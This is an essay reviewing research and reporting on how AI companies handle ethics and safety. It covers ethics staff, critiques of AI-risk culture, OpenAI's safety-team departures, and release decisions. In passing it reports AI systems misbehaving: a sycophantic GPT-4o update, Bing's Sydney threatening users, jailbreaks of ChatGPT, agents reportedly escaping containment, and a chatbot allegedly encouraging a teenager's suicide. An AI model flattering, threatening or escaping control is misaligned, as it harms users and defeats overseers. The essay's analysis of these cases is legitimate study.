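None of these researchers followed a single complaint through all four steps, but they documented the steps separately. The consultant who thought good data would prevent any issue was treating harm as a defect. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. He often had no answer, because the target depends on what fairness means in each case. Other interviewees recalled problems for which the right remedy was not to use AI for the feature at all, and a fairness score cannot show when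 that is so. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that when ethics staff joined a major launch, they were told that they had three months before the product shipped and that "it doesn't matter what you find". That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Published principles often leave out the question of whether to build an AI system at all. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, examined prominent statements in favour of ethical AI and found their outlook deterministic and centred on experts. A statement that assumes AI is coming can only address how to build it well.

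It can make sense to treat harms as defects, because many of them are defects and engineers know how to fix those. Ahlawat and colleagues found that when ethics staff built a fairness measurement into the testing software that every team used, they reached far more products than they could have by visiting each team. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Outsiders therefore seldom learn of cases where someone asked whether to ship a product and the company decided not to. The interviews show that companies can skip this question, but they don't establish how often that happens.

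Metcalf and colleagues compare this pattern to the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, such as a crew or a mission, and technology companies had not. This criticism fits frontier AI companies less well now that they have safety frameworks.

### Selling ethics to product teams

Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described product teams as agreeable and glad to help ethics staff, until helping threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the budget and the schedule, and companies judged employees by measures such as revenue or monthly users. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

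So ethics staff learned to present their work as a way to improve products. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works when a harm also annoys customers, but works badly when the harm falls on somebody else. In a later report on ethics owners, Moss and Metcalf (2020) found that companies have information only about their users, so staff struggle to learn how a product affects anyone else.

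The same intern worked at a company that made its money from keeping people engaged. His task was to find evidence that slowing the product down would prevent real harm and that doing nothing would lose the company more money. He never saw any that was strong enough. As with the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof fell on the people who raised concerns. That burden came from how the company measured success, and it would have existed even if every manager had been a pessimist about technology.

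One director, who did not work on ethics, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said he had never needed to, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer fits the meritocratic assumption that a capable organisation will notice its own mistakes, though he may also have wanted to defend his employer to a stranger.

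Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments persuaded product teams to make changes: that a law required the change, that it would make the product better, or that the company faced a public relations crisis. The legal argument was the most effective. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer saying that a regulation required something would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Problems that fitted none of the arguments rarely got attention, even when staff knew about them. Interviewees at different companies said that people inside the company had known before release about some of the faults in generative AI products that later dominated the news. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

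A legal requirement doesn't change what product managers think about technology. If it can still settle a dispute that months of persuasion could not, then a lack of authority explains much of the weakness of ethics staff, whatever product managers believe. Belief could still help explain why nobody gave ethics staff authority. Some of them also didn't want it. The applied scientist who worked on the three-month launch, for example, was frustrated by product teams that cut corners but thought product managers should make the final decision.

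Ethical concerns can be narrowed during product development even without a profit motive. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and staff of companies and charities. Nearly everyone in this field cares about the cause, yet the researchers found that people narrowed some ethical concerns, postponed others and never acted on the rest, depending partly on their profession. For example, software treats some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but people who do sex work by choice also use them in their advertisements. An investigator may see these features as a useful lead, while a support worker may see a threat to someone's safety. The sample is small and includes commercial developers, but the findings count against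 any theory that blames only greed or only faith in technology.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as a sign of the risks they faced. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have since published the most sweeping theory of belief in the AI industry. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they argue that accelerationists and people who fear an AI catastrophe belong to the same intellectual tradition.

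TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists all look forward, in different ways, to technology that frees humans from their biological limits. Rationalists belong to an online community devoted to better reasoning, and many of them worry about AI. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that followers use both the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction to justify building AGI.

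Gebru and Torres's most practical argument is that a system meant to do anything can't be adequately tested for safety. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can write a similar specification for these "unscoped" systems, which Gebru and Torres therefore call "inherently unsafe". This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. A frontier company can reply that it tests for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, but passing those tests is little evidence that a system is free of dangers nobody thought of.

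In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky is a founder of the rationalist community and wants the world to stop building advanced AI. His warnings about AI apparently helped to start the company that set off the race to build it. Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so he was in a position to know the reasons for it, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

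Many of the people Gebru and Torres describe reject the description. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka of the rationalist forum LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, call the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines contradictory beliefs. These critics are defending their own side, but the philosopher Seth Lazar also finds the thesis highly polemical and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

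A more serious difficulty is that shared intellectual roots predict very little about what people do. The Center for AI Safety's political arm supported California's SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. If the two sides have the same roots, those roots can't explain why they disagreed about the bill. Gebru and Torres could answer that Altman, Amodei and Musk all feared AI and built it anyway. That is a fair point about the founders of three companies, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, or Yann LeCun, who built AI without fearing it. The ideas' eugenic origins have even less bearing on a company's safety culture, since people can adopt an idea without sharing the purposes of those who first held it.

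### The culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, including Ahlawat and Winecoff, published a narrower study, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", in the same issue of *First Monday*. They examined four activities through which the AI safety community recruits people and forms its views: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote *Owning Ethics*, co-edited the issue.

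Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student might read about extinction risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation with similar concerns, win a grant from a sympathetic foundation and then publish research on another forum, where most readers accept the same premises. Moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate. Members then bring the community's assumptions into jobs in companies, universities and government. A company that recruits its safety team mainly from this community may get people who are very alert to the dangers the community discusses but less alert to others, such as discrimination.

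The community's defenders can point out that its members disagree on public forums about how likely a catastrophe is and whether working for an AI company makes one less likely. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Most young research fields also have a few funders and many shared assumptions, and AI ethics researchers have their own conferences and consensus. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, came to fear an AI catastrophe after long careers outside the community. A closed culture is a good reason to have outsiders check its claims, but it isn't evidence that the claims are wrong.

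### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how such work is seen.

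Company practices have improved since *Owning Ethics*. In the earlier studies, companies often tested for bias only after a scandal or because one employee cared about it. Studies published since 2023 more often describe set procedures and dedicated jobs. Some employers count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to fit their tests into schedules set by the people whose work they are testing. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The problem is worse at start-ups, which are struggling to survive. These figures count studies rather than companies, and frustrated employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a researcher. But the same complaint appears in so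 many separate studies that it is unlikely to come from only a few workplaces.

The review also contains some rare evidence linking optimism to practice. In a 2023 study, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions and showed little awareness of responsible AI. Several other studies found that Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about technological progress and tended to play down responsible AI. This pattern fits the idea that techno-optimism weakens caution, but the practitioners often said that their employers put innovation before ethics, and such employers could have encouraged both the optimism and the neglect. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia.

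To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to watch people make decisions, which they have seldom done. Deng and colleagues count 106 studies that used interviews, but only three that observed and questioned people as they worked and two that ran controlled experiments.

Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as software that makes predictions about people. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't know how far the findings apply to generative AI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that need study, because their speed and the stakes of their work may create distinct problems. Access will be difficult to get, since Ali and colleagues had to contact more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements. Jasmine Sun did get researchers at frontier companies to talk,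 as did Field and colleagues, but both asked mostly about what the researchers expected from AI, and much less about what happened when someone at work wanted to delay a release.

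## Hiring, status and the fate of safety teams

The belief that technology is inherently good can affect safety at an AI company long before the company sets a launch date, because it influences who works there. Where most people hold this belief, graduates may avoid safety work, employees who doubt it may leave, and managers may give safety teams too few resources. Resignations, team closures and reporting lines often become public, but the reasons for them are harder to establish.

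### The "doomer" label

Accelerationists disparage anyone who fears an AI catastrophe as a "doomer". Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that Silicon Valley's factions disagree about much, but that many of them share a firm belief in technological progress. To people with that belief, a doomer seems to oppose what made the world rich. In the caricature, doomers would have banned the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone farming.

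Sun told her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, that this makes a difference inside AI companies because very few people can do frontier research, so their choice of what to work on matters a lot. She thinks the label puts "very impressionable young people" off safety work and steers them towards capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. She also says it has become fashionable to advertise a lack of scruples, which she calls vice signalling. Her examples are the start-ups Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything", and Mechanize, which wants to automate all human labour.

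Three researchers from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize in April 2025. The company builds simulated work tasks that AI companies use to train their models, and its backers include Patrick Collison. Donors concerned about AI safety had helped fund Epoch, so the founders made roughly the move that Sun describes. But they gave a different reason for it, arguing in an essay that October that full automation is inevitable and that people should want it sooner because of the wealth it will create. This is good evidence that determinism and optimism together can guide a career, but it doesn't show that the founders cared whether anyone called them doomers.

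Sun has spoken to many young workers but has published no figures on their career choices, so her argument about status is still a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by asking students which jobs they want and which they have ruled out, then following them for several years. If Sun is right, students who spend time among start-up founders should lose interest in safety work more often than equally able students who don't. Application figures from a single company would also help. If the company paid safety and capabilities researchers the same, salaries couldn't explain a fall in safety applications after a wave of ridicule.

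The field's growth gives the hypothesis little support. Stephen McAleese, who tracks AI safety organisations, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The field grew while the insult was spreading, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

Money could explain much of what Sun has seen. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said half her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI companies. Those jobs pay extremely well whether or not they concern safety. Cluely offered money as well as notoriety, since Andreessen Horowitz led a $15 million investment in it in June 2025.

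Sun says the stigma is strongest among venture capitalists and start-ups and weaker inside the frontier companies, where plenty of doomers work. Technical safety researchers have funding and their colleagues' respect, partly because Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists behind the field's main breakthroughs share their worries. Companies also have a commercial reason to support safety work, since a model that doesn't do what its users want is hard to sell. But that reason probably protects only work that improves the product. Ethics staff at older technology companies similarly got help until their work threatened to delay a launch.

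Sun worries more about people who study AI companies from outside. Journalists and policy researchers can lose standing if colleagues associate them with effective altruism or fears of extinction, and they earn far less than company staff. She knows independent writers and policy advocates who have left for jobs at AI companies. If many others do the same, the stigma may harm outside scrutiny more than it harms the companies' own safety teams.

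### The split that created Anthropic

Disagreement can also drive people out of a company, which makes those who stay more alike in their views. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues went with him, including his sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark, the policy director. They founded Anthropic the next year.

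Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that after building GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group at OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they also needed work on alignment and safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that it is more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with somebody else's. *End of an Era*, published in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, repeats a report, which Anthropic disputes, that the group tried to push Altman out over safety before leaving.

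Amodei gave his reasons years afterwards, when he was running a rival company that marketed itself as more careful. Still, they come from the person who made the decision, so there is better evidence that belief caused this split than that it caused anything that later happened to OpenAI's safety teams. Amodei's group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build powerful AI and whom to trust with it, but this was not a split between optimists and pessimists about technology. His group had led the work on GPT-3 and was unusually confident that larger models would succeed.

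All seven OpenAI employees who wrote a 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2 had left the company by the end of 2024. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, Jeffrey Wu and Miles Brundage left earlier in 2024, and Alec Radford left in December.

Some people who left OpenAI later also joined Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, joined in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined that August. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. That ratio covers all kinds of engineers, many of whom may simply have wanted shares in a faster-growing company.

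The sorting is also imperfect. Schulman said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and was not leaving OpenAI over a lack of support for alignment research. Six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also went there, while Sutskever started his own company. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of Preparedness, the team that tests for catastrophic risks.

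A high rate of founder departures is weak evidence of a quarrel about safety unless the people leaving say so, because founders of AI companies often leave anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders were still there after Schulman left. xAI had also lost half its founders by February 2026, less than three years after it began, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The two who left that week posted friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

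Even partial sorting can reinforce itself. Obsolete points out that a safety researcher who publicly condemns an employer may press it to improve, but will also discourage other cautious people from applying. In his farewell message to OpenAI staff, Brundage warned against groupthink and said the company needed employees who cared about its mission and were willing to speak up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave a similar warning about every company in the race. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that he said the majority's views and the staff's incentives determine what seems reasonable inside a company. He was not surprised that companies conclude their winning would be good for humanity. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI than OpenAI's do, but they have the same incentive to reach that conclusion. So even a company full of people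 who fear AI could have nobody asking whether it should build the next model.

### Superalignment and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The plan showed a good deal of faith in technology, because the team hoped to build an AI system that would do much of the alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers need computing power because they test their ideas by training and running models.

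The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a company with 100,000 chips makes such a pledge and has 400,000 a year later, the promised 20,000 chips are only 5% of the new total. OpenAI also spread the 20% over four years, so it could have given the team little at first without technically breaking the promise.

OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after creating it, too soon to test the wording. Fortune reported in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never received close to 20%. Leike, who saw the shortage first-hand, wrote as he resigned that the team had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. Some of the team's members moved to other groups, where they could continue similar projects.

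Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concludes that OpenAI put profit ahead of public safety. He rejects the explanation that the company was just closing a division it no longer needed while the division's heads tried to stay relevant. Both men were outstanding AI researchers, he argues, and could have moved to well-paid work on capabilities.

Salib's argument is good evidence that Leike was sincere, but weaker evidence of why managers refused the chips. Sutskever's exit also had another obvious cause, since he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost. His team had therefore lost much of its influence with the chief executive months before it closed. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's paying users needed the same scarce chips. No executive is on record as refusing the team chips because technology is good by default or because the team's fears were foolish. There is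 strong evidence that managers gave the team a low priority, but only circumstantial evidence that techno-optimism was the reason.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. His count excluded people who worked on the safety of existing products, and he had left the company four months earlier, so he was probably relying partly on friends there. He named eight people who had gone, including Schulman, Wu and the researcher Collin Burns. He thought they had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up", though he said he couldn't speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute his figures or offer others, but said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

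His figures also show that growth can reduce the safety staff's share of a company even if none of them leave. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. Thirty AGI safety staff were about 4% of the smaller company, and 16 were about 1% of the larger one. If all 30 had stayed, they would still have fallen to less than 2%. On these rough numbers, hiring in other departments reduced their share about as much as the departures did. Managers can cause this by hiring more salespeople and product engineers, whatever they believe about technology.

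### Reorganisation as an explanation

OpenAI later broke up other teams. Brundage led one called AGI Readiness, which advised executives on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready. He wanted to publish more freely and said the company's constraints had "become too much", although he thought some were reasonable. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the rest among other teams. Brundage said that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree that the world wasn't ready. If he was right, they can't have closed the team out of a belief that it was.

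The Mission Alignment team, which Altman announced in September 2024, took over some of Brundage's projects. It had seven members under Joshua Achiam and promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer first reported its closure in February 2026, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company but couldn't say exactly where the members had gone. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up". He became the company's chief futurist and resigned that July. Nothing public links the closure to anyone's view of technology, and routine reorganisation is a plausible explanation for moving seven people.

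Preparedness matters more to releases, because OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and gave decisions about safeguards to a committee whose chair rotates yearly. It later advertised for a new head of Preparedness at a salary of $555,000 and hired Scandinaro.

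Preparedness soon changed again. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that days earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had escaped from containment. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and nobody appears to have lost a job. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work, so the dispute is partly over whether specialists who report to the same person still count as a team.

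Dividing the work could still make danger harder to see. A model might be somewhat useful to hackers and somewhat able to improve itself. Specialists who each saw one result might reasonably judge it acceptable, while someone who saw both would be alarmed. Diane Vaughan called this problem at NASA "structural secrecy." Jain could put the results together at OpenAI if she has the time and the authority. A former employee complained to Obsolete in 2025 of never being able to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures were so siloed.

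In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, and the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave staff a reason at the time. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he told them that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes a statement in which he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.

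Chen assumed that safety staff must adapt to the speed of releases. He didn't say why OpenAI had to release models so quickly, and competition or revenue could explain the pace as well as optimism could. His case for integration is reasonable, since a researcher who joins a project early can catch a fault while it is still easy to fix. But a safety manager who wants to stop a launch now reports to an executive who is also responsible for producing models. After the *Columbia* disaster, investigators recommended that NASA set up a technical authority with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or budget.

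Executives outside safety also left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer alongside the heads of safety and ethics. One source called the exits a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders before OpenAI's IPO. This supports the view that the departures of safety staff were part of a general shake-up.

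Which jobs OpenAI kept is more informative than who left them. It immediately named a new chief revenue officer, and it filled Heidecke's post, which Weng had held before him. But when the leaders of Superalignment and AGI Readiness left, it broke up their teams. OpenAI has thus kept the job of making current models safe to sell more reliably than the job of preparing for much more powerful ones. Its leaders might prefer the first kind of work because they think later dangers will prove manageable, but that work also has customers, which would explain the pattern without any such belief.

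Meta's leaders worried much less about catastrophe than Altman did, but Meta made a similar change. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which dealt with problems such as bias, and moved most of the members into its generative AI product group. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products, which is nearly the reason Chen later gave. It had also cut about 21,000 jobs over the previous year and was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. Since both companies moved safety staff into the groups that built their models, their leaders' beliefs about AI risk can't be the main explanation for this kind of reorganisation.

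### Size and rank in 2026

No public headcount allows a fair comparison of the five companies' safety staff in 2026. Companies count differently, since one may include moderators who block abusive requests and another only researchers who study future systems. Older or partial figures suggest that specialist teams are small. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers said in August 2024 that they numbered roughly 30 to 50, depending on whom they counted. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of the previous year.

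Rank is easier to compare, and the advisers who defined safety culture for the nuclear industry recommended checking it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became responsible for the company's safety framework in 2024. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sponsors its AGI safety work. Meta's superintelligence laboratory had a director of alignment in early 2026, a middling rank in so large a company. At OpenAI, the head of safety reports to a vice-president, while the head of sales is a chief officer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company had placed safety under a research leader twice in under two years.

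A high-ranking safety officer can still lose an argument, particularly if they also want the company's research to advance. Kaplan at Anthropic and Glaese at OpenAI are both in that position, though Kaplan would at least have a founder's standing if he objected.

The most direct testimony that a leader's belief weakened a safety team comes from xAI. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there, and another said that Musk equated safety with censorship. Andreessen had made a similar complaint about rules against harmful output. Both sources were anonymous, however, and the belief attributed to Musk is about free speech, not whether technology is inherently good. He could hold it and still think, as he has often said, that AI might destroy humanity.

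## Release decisions and learning by deployment

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide whether it knows enough about the model to let the public use it. OpenAI usually argues that it will learn things from public use that it could never learn in the laboratory. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, its policy of releasing early and fixing what goes wrong. The policy provides a safety reason for moving quickly, so it is a useful case for examining the influence of optimism about technology.

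### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI claims that society adapts better to AI if people encounter it gradually. In a February 2023 post, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and write rules. New York City's schools adapted in this way on a small scale. They blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, five weeks after its release, and dropped the ban in May, when the chancellor wrote that it had come from knee-jerk fear. If OpenAI had kept its chatbots secret for several more years, the schools would have had to adjust to a far more capable system.

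OpenAI also claims that real use reveals what tests miss. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but managers released it because of the test and trial results. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It also said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. The trial had missed the fault, which supports OpenAI's claim, but the expert testers had noticed something wrong before the release.

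People can accept both claims without thinking that technology is good. Someone who fears AI might want the public to see it early, while there is still time to object. But the claims do assume that failures will be small enough to recover from and that the company will act on what it learns. Altman conceded in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and said that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He gave help for malicious people and an unsafe race as possible reasons for a shift, but didn't say how serious they would have to be.

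Learning from users can also harm them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility, and it introduced parental controls that September. A company can improve its product after a case like this, but too late for the family, who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

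### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI was much more hesitant in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. That February it announced the model but released only a version about a twelfth its size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It had no proof that anyone would, so it was acting on the precautionary rule that Andreessen rejects. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it. OpenAI reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

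Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. Two recent graduates showed how little one company can achieve by holding a model back. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full model, they published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of computing power.

In its March 2025 statement "How we think about safety and alignment", OpenAI wrote that it had treated weak systems such as GPT-2 with outsized caution because it had expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now expected a continuous series of improving systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, who had worked on releasing GPT-2, objected that its release had been an early example of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI shared lessons at each step. He also thought the statement set up a burden of proof under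 which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes the idea of continuity. It points out that OpenAI expects AI, within a few years, to start changing the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. MIRI considers this forecast reasonable but thinks it depends on new processes, such as AI improving itself, and not on extending existing trends. It adds that a predictable change isn't necessarily safe.

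By the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI's executives had become much quicker to release models. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that they had told staff in mid-November 2022 to prepare a chatbot, and that the company released it 13 days later. They worried that rivals would release chatbots first, although Google was holding back its own. They also thought releasing an older model would bring in feedback that could improve GPT-4, which was not yet public. Learning from deployment was therefore one of their reasons at the time, along with competition, but the Times did not indicate which mattered more.

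OpenAI knew that the model made things up, and said so when it released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November. Developers had been using closely related models for months, which made a disaster unlikely. The board had no part in the decision. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Users soon found ways around its restrictions, and OpenAI blocked many of these as they appeared.

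This was roughly how iterative deployment was meant to work, but it also changed the conditions for every later release. After ChatGPT succeeded, OpenAI had paying customers to keep, and its competitors hurried to catch up. The policy was intended to give society time to adapt, but it helped start a race that reduced that time.

### A test in India and a week in May

The companies' own procedures had failed before most people had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had used an early version and that the board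 had not reviewed them beforehand.

According to a 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, nobody told OpenAI's directors about the test either. One director found out when an employee stopped them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, which shows that bad news could reach the top of OpenAI by chance. The safety board could not weigh the benefits and dangers of a test it didn't know about, so this case is weak evidence of whether its members were too optimistic.

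The test may also have produced a warning. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was rude and misbehaved. Microsoft launched its new Bing widely in February 2023, and the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. It isn't certain that the first user had met the GPT-4 version, but if they had, Microsoft already had the information that early deployment is meant to provide and released the product more widely without fixing the fault.

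OpenAI took more care with the main release of GPT-4, in March 2023, spending over six months on safety work. The Financial Times later quoted a tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI spent much less time testing GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a 13 May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. The Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had nine days and worked up to 20 hours a day, and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual conference. That motive was competitive, and the Journal's sources did not mention any belief that technology is safe by default.

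OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Journal also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its own report that August, OpenAI rated the model only slightly above the line between low and medium risk, and its rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. The decision to release the model may therefore have been right. But testers can't know they are right without time to check their work, and a good outcome can persuade managers that a week of testing is enough.

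### When a rival has already released

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

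The clause rests on the sensible determinist argument that withholding a model prevents little harm if hackers can use a rival's. OpenAI at least wrote the clause in advance and attached conditions to it.

This argument is weaker when several companies use it. After one careless release, each of the others can truthfully say that its own model adds little to a danger that already exists. Together, their models may add a lot, because more people use them and attackers have more of them to try. If the careless company later fixes or withdraws its model, the companies that relaxed their standards in response have no obligation to tighten them again, so the least careful developer would have set the standard for everyone. Anthropic has also loosened its commitments to pause, so OpenAI is not the only company whose caution depends on what others do.

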